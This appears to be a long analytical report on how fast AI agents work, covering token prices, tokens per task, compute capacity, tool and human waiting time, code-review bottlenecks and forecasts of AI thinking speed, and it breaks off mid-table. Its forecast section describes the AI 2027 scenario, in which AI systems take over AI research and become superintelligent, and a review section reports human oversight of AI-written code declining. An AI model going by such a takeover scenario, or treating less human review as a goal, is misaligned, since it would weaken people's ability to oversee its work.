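Such estimates depend heavily on the method, as an earlier analysis by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues shows. When they sorted freely downloadable models by their score on a knowledge test and used only record-low prices, the improvement was 7- to 28-fold per year, averaging about 12-fold. When they included all these models and adjusted for the score, it was only 3- to 4-fold per year. Record-low prices come from the most efficient models, whereas developers built many of the others with different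 aims.

The 3-fold figure may be a bit high. Gundlach and colleagues compare it with an experimental study that found a 3.1-fold gain in energy efficiency on the same hardware, but that gain took from 2023 to 2025, or about 1.8-fold per year.

A 3-fold gain per year could make text generation for a fixed task anywhere from no faster to three times as fast each year, depending on its source. If models need a third of the tokens, generation takes a third of the time. If a model with a third of the parameters does equally well, Erdil's rule makes each token about 1.7 times as fast. Better methods for sharing a chip among many requests make tokens cheaper without making any single request faster. Gundlach and colleagues found gains both in the number of active parameters needed for a given score and in the cost per parameter, so the actual speedup is probably somewhere in between. The commonly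 cited estimate that training also becomes about 3 times as efficient per year is even weaker evidence about speed, because it concerns the computation needed to build a model.

The price data are a poor guide to agents' speed for two reasons. Gundlach and colleagues chose the cheapest provider of each model because faster service costs more, so their trend describes slow service. They also found that input tokens became cheaper almost twice as fast as output tokens, but agents spend most of their model time on output.

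### Tokens per task

Few evaluators publish how many tokens a model used, so hardly any direct measurements span several years. The number of tokens needed for a fixed score seems to have changed little at first. Epoch AI, in a note quoted by the blog Simian Words, compared the price per token with the cost of a whole test for six of its trends and found that the two fell at similar rates. In the trend with the largest difference, the price per token fell 400-fold per year and the cost of the test 200-fold, so the number of tokens doubled each year.

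More recently, the number of tokens needed for a fixed score may have fallen. Roodman's cost per question fell 13-fold per year, while the prices per token in Zhu's closest series fell at most 2.3-fold per year. These rates cover different models; if they applied to the same ones, the number of tokens per question would have to fall almost sixfold per year. Zhu couldn't establish whether the price per task fell, because Zhu has token counts for only 14 of the 87 models behind Epoch AI's trend, all from mid-2026. Some reduction in tokens is still plausible, because a stronger model can often match an old score with its reasoning switched off, which saves most of the tokens.

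Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, estimates that frontier agents wrote about 100,000 times as many tokens per task at the end of 2025 as seven years earlier. That is about 5-fold growth per year, compared with about 3.5-fold for METR's time horizon. Agents therefore seem to write roughly 1.5 times as many tokens each year for each hour of human work they replace. The estimate is rough, and METR lets agents use far more tokens than they need. But it fits the finding by Gundlach and colleagues that running a benchmark with the newest models costs as much as it used to or more. The average cost of a SWE-bench Verified run rose about 10% per year, and runs with some models cost thousands of dollars.

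Models from the same period also differ greatly. In *EmbodiedLab* (2026), agents use a simulated robot to carry out experiments. The last column shows how long the writing would take at 50 tokens per second:

| Model | Output tokens per run | Writing time at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 31,000 | 10 min |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 53,000 | 18 min |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 151,000 | 50 min |
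| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 257,000 | 86 min |
| Kimi K3 | 302,000 | 101 min |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 523,000 | 174 min |

Qwen writes 17 times as many tokens as Astra. If its output tokens cost a seventeenth as much, the customer would pay the same for output but wait almost three hours instead of ten minutes. Qwen would have to generate about 840 tokens per second to finish as quickly as Astra.

A model with cheaper tokens can cost more per completed task. *OpenRUA* (2026), which tests language-model agents that control robots, compared three Claude models at list prices. Sonnet 5 had the lowest price per token but cost $93.30 per successful run, compared with $18.90 for Opus 5 and $11.20 for Fable 5.1. Sonnet succeeded in 24% of its runs, so it needed about four runs for each success, at roughly $22 per run. It also took more turns than the other two. A customer who repeated the task until it succeeded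 would therefore spend more time as well as more money.

Using more tokens per turn doesn't necessarily make a run more expensive. At a higher reasoning effort, Astra wrote a median of 122 tokens per turn instead of 90, but its average cost per run fell from $11.80 to $10.00, presumably because it needed fewer turns.

### The hourly cost of an agent

If long tasks need ever more tokens, agents may cost more than people on the longest tasks they can do. Ord examined this in December 2025 by dividing the cost of a task at a model's 50% time horizon by the length of that horizon. By this measure, an agent that costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours costs $10 per hour, however long the agent takes.

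Ord's data come from a METR chart that shows how long a task each model can finish as spending on tokens rises. The curves rise steeply at first and then level off. Each model's cost per hour of task length is lowest at what Ord calls its sweet spot, beyond which cost grows faster than task length. At their sweet spots, the models cost from $0.40 per hour (Grok 4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) to $40 (o3), compared with about $120 for a human software engineer. Near their limits, Grok 4 costs $13 per hour and o3 costs $350.

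GPT-5 costs about $13 per hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 per hour on two-hour tasks, or about $10 and $240 per task. A task 2.7 times as long therefore costs about 25 times as much. If most of the money is spent on tokens that the agent writes in sequence, the run also takes roughly 25 times as long.

Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs, so Ord concluded that practical use will increasingly lag behind METR's trend. He called the evidence moderate. The chart covers few models, and the prices for OpenAI's models are METR's estimates, which Ord suspected were several times too high.

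Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, came to the opposite conclusion. It estimates that the leading models complete tasks at their 50% horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost, and that this share hasn't risen as the models have improved. If a person costs $120 per hour, the agent would do an hour of that person's work for $3.60. On this view, the bills have grown because the tasks have become longer. Ord's doubts about the OpenAI prices could explain part of the 33-fold gap for GPT-5, but probably not all of it.

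The disagreement matters less for running time. Even if the agent's cost stays at 3% of the human cost, a task eight times as long costs eight times as much and, at unchanged token prices, uses about eight times as many tokens. Ord's figures imply that token use grows even faster.

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, Jean-Stanislas Denain responds to Ord's related argument that reinforcement learning improves models largely by letting them make good use of longer outputs. He agrees with much of this and adds that harder tasks often need more steps by their nature. More reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of these steps into a single forward pass. His main objection is that the resulting cost burden doesn't last. As gu-log's *AI Inference Costs Drop 5-10x Every Year* (2026) summarises it, the cost of any given capability falls 5- to 10-fold per year, so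 a task that costs $50,000 today might cost $5,000 in a year and $500 in two.

If the trend continues, money should be less of a worry, but a lower price doesn't remove any steps. If the $500 run still contains the same chain of tokens and the model writes at the same speed, the customer waits as long as before.

### World capacity and the price of speed

The number of agents that can run at once depends on the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens per second NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 racks could have produced at the end of 2025. There were about 48,000 of them, and they made up roughly 40% of the world's AI computing power. The estimate assumes that all of them serve Kimi K2.6 and every user gets at least 35 tokens per second.

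For each rack, Epoch AI worked out how long the arithmetic and the memory traffic take, both for reading inputs and for writing outputs. A rack can use its spare arithmetic capacity to read new inputs while it writes, so the slower of the two totals sets the pace. Epoch AI then included speculative decoding and corrected the result with measured runs. This gave about 400,000 tokens per second for a GB200 rack with short inputs. Dividing the totals for all racks by 35 gives the number of agents that could write at the same time:

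| Input per request | Output tokens per second, all racks | Agents writing at once |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 tokens | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 tokens | 500 million | 14 million |

The racks could support more agents than this because agents spend part of their time waiting for tools. Other chips would add to the total, while a model larger than Kimi K2.6 would reduce it.

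Epoch AI expected this capacity to grow 3.4-fold per year. Its more recent *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. But demand seems to be growing faster still. The number of tokens Google processes has grown about tenfold per year, and one estimate for all providers together shows similar growth. Epoch AI also calculated that if every software engineer who uses AI daily used as many tokens as staff at Meta or Apple, they would together need between 200 million and 4 billion output tokens per second. With very long inputs, the racks in the table could produce only 500 million per second.

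These measures of demand are weak because nobody outside the companies knows how many of the tokens come from small models. If the measures are roughly right, demand grows two to three times as much as supply each year, and providers have to ration. Anthropic has already cut quotas at peak hours and encouraged customers to use its models at other times. Zhu's index showed no price decline in early 2026, which would also fit a shortage, but seven months of noisy data aren't enough to establish one.

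A shortage of computing capacity can lengthen runs even if chips keep getting faster. Providers can put more requests on each rack, which slows down every request, and requests may also have to queue. In the simplest model of a queue, the average wait is u ÷ (1 − u) times the time needed to serve one request, where u is the share of time the server is busy. The wait is therefore 4 times the service time at 80% use and 19 times at 95%. Large providers can spread requests over many racks, so their queues should be much shorter, but an agent may have to wait again in every round. A two-second wait in each round adds ten minutes to a run with 300 rounds.

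Customers could pay to avoid this, but a shortage also raises the premium for speed. In the earlier example of a GB200 rack, 1,000 requests get 105 tokens per second each, and 10,000 requests get 36. The rack produces 3.4 times as many tokens at the slower speed, so a fast token should cost about 3.4 times as much. If slow tokens cost $1 per million, fast ones cost $3.40. If a shortage then doubles the price of using the rack, slow tokens cost $2 and fast ones $6.80, so the premium rises from $2.40 to $4.80.

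Epoch AI expects a shortage to push everyday users towards smaller models and leave the largest ones to customers whose work justifies the price. Everyday users might then get faster answers, because smaller models need less time per token. Customers who need the largest models for agents with long inputs are the most likely to face slow or expensive service.

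## Agents at work: waiting for tools, experiments and people

Faster text generation does not shorten an agent's wait for tests, web pages and experiments. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) analysed about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code and Codex for their daily work. Tools took 60% of the time between a request and the agent's final answer. Even if the models had generated text instantly, the agents would have finished only about 1.7 times as fast.

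### The limit on faster generation

Suppose generating text takes a share f of a run and everything else takes the remaining 1 − f. If the model becomes k times as fast, generation shrinks to f ÷ k and the rest stays the same, so:

**speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − f) + f ÷ k)**

As k grows, f ÷ k approaches zero and the speedup approaches 1 ÷ (1 − f). This is Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument about parallel computers in 1967. The limit on dividing work among subagents has the same form.

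| Share of the run spent generating (f) | Generation twice as fast | Ten times as fast | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 10 |

The middle row is for the invented 60-minute run, with 40 minutes of generation and 20 of tool time. Once generation is ten times as fast, the run takes 24 minutes, 20 of them spent on tools, so faster tools become much more valuable. Making the tools three times as fast would alone save 13 minutes of the original 60, a speedup of 1.3. Combined with the faster model, it would cut the run to less than 11 minutes, a speedup of 5.6.

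### Tool time in different kinds of work

Two studies break down running time for several kinds of work. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Not All AI Agents Are Equal*, ran Google's Gemini 3 Flash on seven benchmarks. Chang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads*, measured ten applications, and in five of them the model wasn't the main cause of delay. The table combines their results with those from other studies, and its last column applies Amdahl's law.

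| Kind of work | Study | Time outside generation | Most that instant generation could gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-learning research | Chang and colleagues | 90% | 1.1 times |
| Operating a desktop | Chang and colleagues | over 70% | under 1.4 times |
| Questions about stored documents | Choi and colleagues | 62% | 1.6 times |
| Everyday coding | Zhu and colleagues | 60% | 1.7 times |
| Short web searches | Choi and colleagues | about 60% | 1.7 times |
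| Coding benchmarks | Choi and colleagues | 39% | 2.6 times |
| Hard web research | Bai and colleagues | 37% | 2.7 times |
| General assistant tasks | Yuan and colleagues | up to 29% | at least 3.5 times |
| General assistant tasks | Bai and colleagues | 19% | 5.3 times |
| Company databases | Bai and colleagues | 16% | 6.3 times |

These shares depend on the equipment as well as on the work, since a slow model reduces the share of time spent on tools and a slow test machine increases it. Chang and colleagues' desktop agent spent over 70% of its time on the simulated desktop, but when Aggarwal and colleagues ran GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark, the computer took only 13 of 90 seconds. The desktop row therefore probably reflects the particular setup tested more than desktop work in general.

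The differences within coding seem more meaningful. Benchmark tasks usually involve one well-defined problem, whereas the developers in the TraceLab data also built systems and ran evaluations that could take hours. They were mostly studying computer systems, so they may start more long jobs than ordinary programmers. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) also found that when agents had a fixed amount of time to work in, running tools took a high share of it, from 54% to 73% depending on the model.

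In the TraceLab data, the median request had 29 seconds of generation and 0.3 seconds of tool time. Most tool calls finished within a second, but 4% took longer than a minute. These slow calls accounted for 85% of all tool time, or about half of the total response time, so making everything else instant would only roughly halve the total. Someone who mostly makes small requests would therefore benefit far more from a faster model than someone who runs long jobs.

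Some of the slow calls include time a subagent spends generating text, because Claude Code counts handing work to a subagent as a tool call. A faster model would shorten that time too, so the real limit is somewhat higher than 1.7.

### When a faster model slows the tools down

Amdahl's law holds tool time fixed when the model gets faster, but tools can take longer when many agents share a machine. Choi and colleagues point out that if models respond faster, more tools run at the same time and compete for the same processor.

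In a hypothetical example, 24 agents share a machine with eight processor cores. Each agent generates text for 30 seconds and then runs a test that occupies one core for 10 seconds. On average, six tests run at once, so there is little waiting. If generation became ten times as fast, each round would take 13 seconds instead of 40 if no agent had to wait for a core. But eight cores can finish only eight tests every 10 seconds, so 24 agents need 30 seconds to get one test each. The agents therefore become only 1.3 times as fast, instead of 3.1 times.

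More cores would solve the problem here, and they are cheap compared with AI chips, but they would not help an agent that is waiting for a website. Choi and colleagues limited how many tool calls could start at once and gave more cores to the tasks that needed them. This made the tasks that depend most on the processor up to 5.4 times as fast and cut the average time across a mixture of tasks by up to 32%.

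### Delays that engineers can shorten

Developers built most software tools for people, who hardly notice a half-second delay. At Nvidia's GTC conference in 2026, Google's chief scientist Jeff Dean gave compiler start-up time as an example, according to Computer Weekly's *Advancing to the next frontier of AI*. Few programmers worry about it, but an agent that works much faster than a person may spend much of its time waiting for compilers to start. Dean said that coding tools were already changing and that business software would have to follow, so that agents can get information directly from spreadsheets and documents.

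In the same conversation, Nvidia's chief scientist Bill Dally said he could see relatively big models running at 10,000 to 20,000 tokens per second. The models in the TraceLab data typically ran at 30 to 50, counting the wait for the first token. Dally's speeds would make generation practically instant for the developers in that data, but their agents would still be only about 1.7 times as fast unless their tools got faster too.

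The delay from starting the isolated workspace, or container, is probably among the easiest to remove, because a company could prepare containers before anyone needs them. In *AgentCgroup*, start-up took up to 48% of a run, mostly because the software had to change the ownership of files in container images that averaged 3.5 GB. Without this delay, the runs would have been 1.4 to 1.9 times as fast, about the same gain as from instant generation. The delay matters less to a developer whose agent works in a project folder that is already open.

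Test suites took up much of the remaining tool time, accounting for 73% of the time spent on shell commands with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 45% with GLM-4.7-Flash. In most tasks, the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and these repetitions took 7% of the total time with Haiku and 21% with GLM. Tool time can fall even if no tool gets faster, because an agent could run only the tests that its change affects and a better model would need fewer attempts.

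Web searches are slow partly because agents repeat queries. Chang and colleagues examined 373,678 queries from a search application in everyday use and found that repeated queries made up two thirds of all calls to the search service. Storing the results removed 35% of the redundant calls and cut the total time spent on searches by 19%. If waiting for the web takes half of a run, as it did in the searches by Choi and colleagues, this would make the run about 10% shorter. However, stored results don't help with prices or news, which have to be current.

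Some of the delay comes from the steps around a tool call. For the Codex calls with detailed timings, Zhu and colleagues found that 78 of the 418 hours the agent spent waiting fell outside the tools' running time. They suspect that the longest of these delays occurred while commands waited for approval, which faster hardware can't shorten.

### Experiments that take as long as they take

In the automated research that Chang and colleagues measured, the agent trained machine-learning models and examined the results. Experiments took 90% of the time, and some runs lasted several hours. Instant text generation would make such an agent only 1.1 times as fast. Hardware could help much more by speeding up the experiments, since chips that halved the training time would make the agent 1.8 times as fast.

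Agents can also run independent experiments side by side. An agent that wants to compare ten settings can train ten models in the time it takes to train one, if it has enough chips. But it can't choose the second round of experiments until it has seen the results of the first. A project that needs five rounds of four hours each will take at least 20 hours, however many chips the agent has. A better researcher might need only three rounds, and a smaller experiment might answer the same question in less time.

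Laboratory work is harder to speed up, because faster chips and better algorithms can't shorten a wait that is part of the process being studied. A bacterial culture that has to grow overnight grows no faster for an agent than for a student, and a study of how a material ages may take months. An agent can still plan better experiments and run more of them at once, which may save whole rounds.

### Waiting for people

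People cause far longer delays than tools in ordinary use. Over whole sessions in the TraceLab data, the agents spent 92% of the time waiting for the user's next message:

| How Zhu and colleagues counted the waits | Waiting for the user | Tools | Generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In full | 92.3% | 4.8% | 3.3% |
| At most one hour each | 64.3% | 21.2% | 14.5% |

By the second count, instant generation would make a session 1.2 times as fast, and making tools instant as well would make it 1.6 times as fast. But much of the waiting for developers does no harm. Developers left sessions open overnight or for days, and many were surely busy with something else while the agent waited. The median session had only one request, so it had no such wait.

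Waits matter when they come in the middle of a job. When users replied, the median delay was 1.4 minutes, and one in ten replies took more than 20 minutes. An agent that stops three times to ask a question can easily spend more time waiting for answers than generating text. It can avoid the wait by guessing what the user wants, but if it guesses wrong, someone has to do the work again.

### Review as the next bottleneck

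After an agent writes a change, someone usually has to check it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests (proposed code changes) at a software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief asked its engineers to double their output with AI within a year.

The company reached its target in April 2026, when active developers averaged 44.3 pull requests per month, 2.09 times the 21.2 of early 2025. He and colleagues attribute only part of this increase to AI. Their preferred estimate, which compares each developer with colleagues in the same month, is that AI increased output 1.46-fold. Two other methods, which compared developers only with colleagues who hadn't started using AI yet, gave average gains of 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these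 methods understate a gain that grows with use.

The number of pull requests can also be a poor measure of output, especially once it becomes a target. Developers didn't seem to be splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But nobody measured how useful the extra code was. The company also gave its engineers unlimited use of AI tools, so other companies would probably gain less.

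By the end, the company attributed about 90% of its pull requests to AI, yet output per developer had only doubled, so writing code can't have been the only thing that took time. Total pull requests had grown 3.1-fold but the number of people reviewing them only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle.

The company avoided a bottleneck mostly because reviewers checked less. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests per month, while approvals without comment roughly doubled, so people apparently didn't become faster at careful review. AI reviewers checked 84% of pull requests by the end, up from 19%.

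It isn't clear whether this did any harm. The share of pull requests that developers later had to undo did not rise, and neither did the other rough signs of poor quality. These signs would miss code that works but is hard to maintain, and such problems can take years to appear.

Other organisations show a weaker version of the same pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations working on AI. People reviewed about 80% of ordinary pull requests, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use. The gap disappeared when every contributor was given equal weight, so a few very active contributors seem to be responsible for it. The review rate for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators" fell below 30%, but it was already only about 50% in early 2024, before there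 were signs of AI use.

A company that drops human review gets its software sooner, even if chips and models don't improve. If review takes a day and the agent takes an hour, skipping the review saves more time than any speedup of the agent could. This makes skipping review tempting, but it is risky when mistakes are expensive.

### Saving a person's time

Agents can save people a lot of time without being fast. METR's transcript study covered 5,305 Claude Code sessions from January 2026 and estimated that its seven staff members saved time by factors of about 1.5 to 13 on the work they gave to the agent. The study divided the time the work would have taken without AI by the time the person spent on it, counting only ten-minute periods in which the person typed at least one message.

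Suppose a developer sends one message and leaves, and the agent then works for three hours on a task that would take a person six. The agent is twice as fast as a person, but the study would count ten minutes of human time and find a 36-fold saving. In one real session, the user sent two messages and the agent evaluated 23 software tools. The work would have taken an estimated 13 hours without AI, and the study found a 196-fold saving.

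The person with the largest saving, 11.6-fold on average, also ran the most agents at once. He averaged 2.3 main agents at a time, while the person with the smallest saving, 2.1-fold, averaged hardly more than one. With only seven people, the study can't show that running agents in parallel caused the difference. The person with the largest saving also used Claude Code for more than 11 hours on a typical active day, compared with little more than one hour for the person with the smallest.

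The factors overstate how much more useful work people got done, because people often used the agent for things they wouldn't otherwise have bothered with. In a sample of eight pull requests from one staff member, such work made up nearly half of the estimated time. Several staff members also estimated their own savings, and every estimate was below the study's figure for that person.

Amdahl's law applies to people as well as to agents, so meetings and other work done without AI reduce the overall gain further. In the study's example, a researcher who spends four hours coding with a fourfold time saving and four hours in meetings does 16 + 4 = 20 hours' worth of work in an eight-hour day, a 2.5-fold gain.

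### How long agents run on their own

Most unattended runs are still short. The median request in the TraceLab data took 38 seconds and the average 4.3 minutes, while the longest 1% took 44 minutes or more. Anthropic's usage data show the same pattern, with mostly short stretches of work and a few very long ones. The most intensive user in METR's study prepared detailed plans and instructions for checking the work, and his agents sometimes ran alone for one to three hours or more.

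These times will probably grow even as agents get faster, partly because better agents need less help. Suppose a job takes an agent an hour of work, but it has to stop every ten minutes to ask a question. The usage log shows six runs of ten minutes each. If each of the five replies takes 1.4 minutes, the whole job takes 67 minutes. A newer agent does the same job in 40 minutes without asking anything. The average run in the log is four times as long, although the user gets the result 27 minutes sooner.

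Some long runs also contain very little work. METR's most intensive user sometimes had a program repeatedly send an agent the same instructions until the agent finished. Such a loop can continue after the agent has nothing left to do.

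## Forecasts of agent speed and how they have fared

In April 2023, GPT-4 wrote about as many words per minute as a person thinks, by one common estimate. Forecasters have since predicted five times human speed by 2030 and fifty times by the end of 2027. By the same estimate, the leading models now write roughly five to eleven times as fast as people think, but measured by computation, they are still far slower than a brain. Most of these forecasts are about writing speed, which only partly determines how long an agent takes to finish a job.

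### Five times human speed by 2030

Jacob Steinhardt made his forecast in 2023, a year after arguing that providers can trade throughput for speed. He put human thinking at 380 words per minute, or about 8.3 tokens per second, based on a 2016 estimate by Korba. The figure seemed reasonable because people read at about 300 words per minute and can follow speech at about 400. In his tests, GPT-4 generated 8.2 tokens per second and the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo generated 27.

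Steinhardt expected better chips and software to make models faster and growing model size to make them slower. In one family of open models, a model ten times as large ran at about a quarter of the speed. After more than ten hours with the data, he was still very unsure which effect would be larger. He forecast five times human speed because he saw little practical benefit in going much faster. He gave a 25% chance of less than half human speed and a 25% chance of more than 20 times, and thought this range was probably too narrow.

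In tokens per second, his forecast compares with late 2026 as follows:

| | Times human speed | Tokens per second |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 1 | 8 |
| Forecast for 2030, lower end | 0.5 | 4 |
| Forecast for 2030, median | 5 | 42 |
| Forecast for 2030, upper end | 20 | 167 |
| Forecast for 2030, at a higher price | 125 | 1,042 |
| GPT-6 Astra, maximum effort | 8 | 67 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum effort | 11 | 94 |
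| GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast | up to 90 | up to 750 |

GPT-4o had already passed the median forecast in August 2024, about six years early, and speeds at the standard price have hardly changed since. By the newer definition of output speed, Astra reaches 5.4 times human speed. If speeds stay near this level, the forecast could still be about right in 2030.

Steinhardt's reason for stopping at five looks weaker now. Someone reading along gains little from faster text, but nobody reads most of what an agent writes. Anthropic charged six times the standard price for text that arrived 2.5 times as fast, which suggests that some customers value speeds well above reading pace.

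The figure of 125 assumes that a customer pays five times as much for each operation and gets text 25 times as fast. OpenAI has come close to this speed with Ultrafast, but mostly by using Cerebras's wafers, whereas Steinhardt had in mind spreading a model over a larger number of ordinary chips. OpenAI hasn't announced a price, so we can't check the assumption about cost.

Steinhardt also guessed, very roughly, that models in 2030 would do several days' worth of human work before a person had to reset or redirect them. At five times human speed, a person would have to step in every several hours. METR's time horizon, the nearest measure, had reached at least two working days by spring 2026. That measure overstates how long an agent can go unsupervised on real work, but Steinhardt's guess still looks more likely to be too low than too high.

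### Fifty times human speed by the end of 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI systems taking over AI research and becoming superintelligent by the end of 2027. Its supplement on computing power, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), estimates how many AI systems the leading company could run as researchers and how fast they would think. The supplement's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second.

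Dean assumes that the company uses 6% of its computing power to run these researchers, mostly on a chip of its own design. This chip has the area of 60 H100s, 17.8 TB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 720 TB per second, compared with 576 TB per second for a whole GB200 rack of 72 chips. He also assumes that the company has the equivalent of 4,000 of the new chips for this work in early 2027 and 10,000 by the end of the year.

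The number of copies and their speed then depend on how the company divides the chips. Dean works out two extremes for 1,000 chips and a model with 10 trillion parameters, stored in 4 bits each:

| | Many slow copies | Few fast copies |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sharing one set of weights | 1 | 10 |
| Copies per set of weights | 440 | 10 |
| Copies in total | 440,000 | 1,000 |
| Data to read per token | 16 TB | 5.3 TB |
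| Tokens per second for each copy | 45 | 1,350 |

The weights take up 5 TB, and each copy has its own cache of about 25 GB for 20,000 tokens of text. With 440 copies, the caches add 11 TB. Dean expects the company to choose a point in between. If four chips share one set of weights and serve 300 copies, for example, they have to read 12.5 TB per token and can read 2,880 TB per second, which gives 230 tokens per second. This is the speed Dean lists for early 2027. It rises during the year, largely because the AI researchers find ways to get the same ability from a smaller model:

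| Quarter of 2027 | Copies | Parameters | Tokens per second | Times human speed, at 10 words per second | Times human speed, at Steinhardt's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 300,000 | 10 trillion | 230 | 17 | 28 |
| Second | 400,000 | 10 trillion | 290 | 22 | 35 |
| Third | 500,000 | 5 trillion | 360 | 27 | 43 |
| Fourth | 600,000 | 2 trillion | 430 | 32 | 52 |

These numbers don't quite match the summary. Its figures of 50 times human speed and 500 words per second imply that people think at 10 words per second, but 430 tokens are only about 320 words. At Steinhardt's human rate of 8.3 tokens per second, 430 tokens per second is about 50 times human speed, so the summary may mix two estimates of human speed. The summary also gives a million copies, while the table gives 600,000. Elsewhere Dean gives an average of about 20 times human speed for 2027, so the forecast is better read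 as "20 to 50 times".

The forecast isn't due until the end of 2027, but Ultrafast already exceeds 430 tokens per second, so a strong model can reach the forecast speed. The leading models, as served at standard speeds, would have to become about five to ten times as fast within roughly a year, after two years of almost no change. Epoch AI's corrected formulas give only 127 tokens per second for a GB200 rack, even when it serves a single request, or perhaps 380 with good speculative decoding.

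Dean also left out the delay between chips. He was fairly confident that it wouldn't matter much, but on today's hardware it would. If each token took an extra 5 milliseconds, the fixed delay Epoch AI found, 230 tokens per second would fall to 107 and the extreme of 1,350 to 174.

A company could probably run hundreds of thousands of copies well before it could run each of them at 50 times human speed. Epoch AI estimates that, at the end of 2025, the world's GB200 and GB300 racks could have served about 170 million agents with inputs of 25,000 tokens. Those agents would use a much smaller model and write about a twelfth as fast as Dean's, so his number of copies and Epoch's aren't directly comparable.

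The forecast also depends on the rest of the scenario. In Dean's forecast, AI research by the last quarter of 2027 is progressing 2,000 times as fast as it would without AI, which allows the company to shrink the model. Without that acceleration, the company would have to run the 10-trillion-parameter model more slowly or run fewer copies of it.

### A program in ten milliseconds

*LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025), an essay by the writer Gwern, discusses what speeds are possible with enough money and effort, but gives no date for reaching them. It starts from a demonstration in which Llama 70B, running at 1,500 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware, finished a small programming task in 1,500 milliseconds. Gwern thinks the same task could take about 10 milliseconds, 150 times as fast.

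The essay lists ten ways to save time, and the savings from several of them multiply. Programmers could design a language for models instead of people, with a huge library of ready-made functions, so that a program takes only a few tokens. Training could compress the model's reasoning into a few forward passes. Developers could shrink the model and merge its layers, and engineers could build the weights into a chip and run it at very high clock speeds, immersed in coolant. Ten such chips could write competing programs while another chip picks the best.

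One of these ideas has since become a product. Taalas's chip has a model built into it and writes 170 tokens in 10 milliseconds. The Cerebras run could have written at most 2,250 tokens in its 1,500 milliseconds, so a program would have to fit in about a thirteenth of that maximum for a chip like Taalas's to meet Gwern's figure of 10 milliseconds. But the chip's model is much smaller than the one in the demonstration, and nobody has shown that it can write equally good programs in so few tokens.

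Gwern's estimate covers only the writing of a program. An agent also has to compile it, test it and often fix it. If a test takes ten seconds, the difference between writing the program in 1,500 milliseconds and in 10 would be hard to notice. Gwern doubts that anyone will need complicated programs this quickly. The estimate is meant to show that human thinking speed isn't a natural limit, and that a fast but mediocre system can beat a smarter one where reaction time decides the outcome, as in high-speed trading.

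### Does AI think faster than people?

In *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Erdil rejects such comparisons with human speed and compares computing capacity instead of words. By a common estimate, the human brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, about as many as an H100. One forward pass of a leading 2024 model took 10¹¹ to 10¹² operations, so a computer with the brain's capacity could run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Models at the time wrote about 50 tokens per second, so Erdil saw "no meaningful sense" in which they thought faster than people.

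He considers total computation the better measure. Eight billion brains do about 8 × 10²⁴ operations per second. Dean expects the world to have AI chips equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. Those chips would do about 10²³ operations per second, an eightieth as many as the brains.

A commenter on the post objected that a chip's rating in operations per second measures computation a user can actually use, while the brain estimate is a guess at what a computer would need to imitate the brain's inner workings. Another method might produce the same thoughts with far less computation. Erdil replied that better software may well reduce the computation GPT-4 needs, too, but that it still makes sense to ask what GPT-4 needs today.

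The same participant said that at 50 tokens per second, a model writes about five lines of code per second, or 18,000 per hour, which is easily 100 times what an average developer manages. The participant admitted that most of this code would be routine or useless, which Erdil saw as the flaw in the comparison. GPT-3.5 and a program that prints random words both write faster than GPT-4, but he would say that GPT-4 thinks faster, because it gets further with a hard problem in the same time.

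Erdil accepted that AI can think faster than people. His claim was about the systems of 2024, after adjusting for the quality of their thinking.

Others wanted to compare speed only on tasks that both models and people can do, because a model that can't solve a problem is neither faster nor slower than a person. The hardest of these tasks are the most informative. By this measure, one participant estimated that language models work at 10 to 100 times human speed.

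Another went further, claiming that AI has been far faster than people at every task it has learned to do. Erdil thought this was true almost by definition, because people tend to say that AI can do a task only once it beats the best humans. In Erdil's example, a chess program on an ordinary computer in 1997 could have matched the world's best players if given vastly more time per move than they had, but nobody described that as slow superhuman chess. A participant replied that people also play better with more time, and that they long stayed ahead of the programs in games by post, where players have days for each move. The two were partly discussing different cases, since Erdil's example gives extra time only to the computer.

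Participants also disagreed about what faster thinking would achieve. In one participant's example, an AI does ten years of engine design in a day, then needs a month to build 1,000 prototypes and another month to test them. Ten such rounds take 20 months, compared with 100 years for people, so the project is only 60 times as fast even though the thinking is over 3,000 times as fast. Another participant thought that an AI with so much time to think would build better simulations and choose designs that are quick to test, so it would need far fewer rounds. The reply was that the data from past experiments is too poor to build simulations that good.

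### How the yardstick changes the answer

Steinhardt's own source shows how much depends on the human rate. According to Korba, people think in fragments, at 380 words per minute. If those fragments were written out as full sentences, they would come to about 4,200 words per minute. Models mostly write full sentences, so it isn't obvious which rate to use:

| Yardstick | Human rate | AI in 2026 | AI speed compared with human speed |
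|---|---|---|---|
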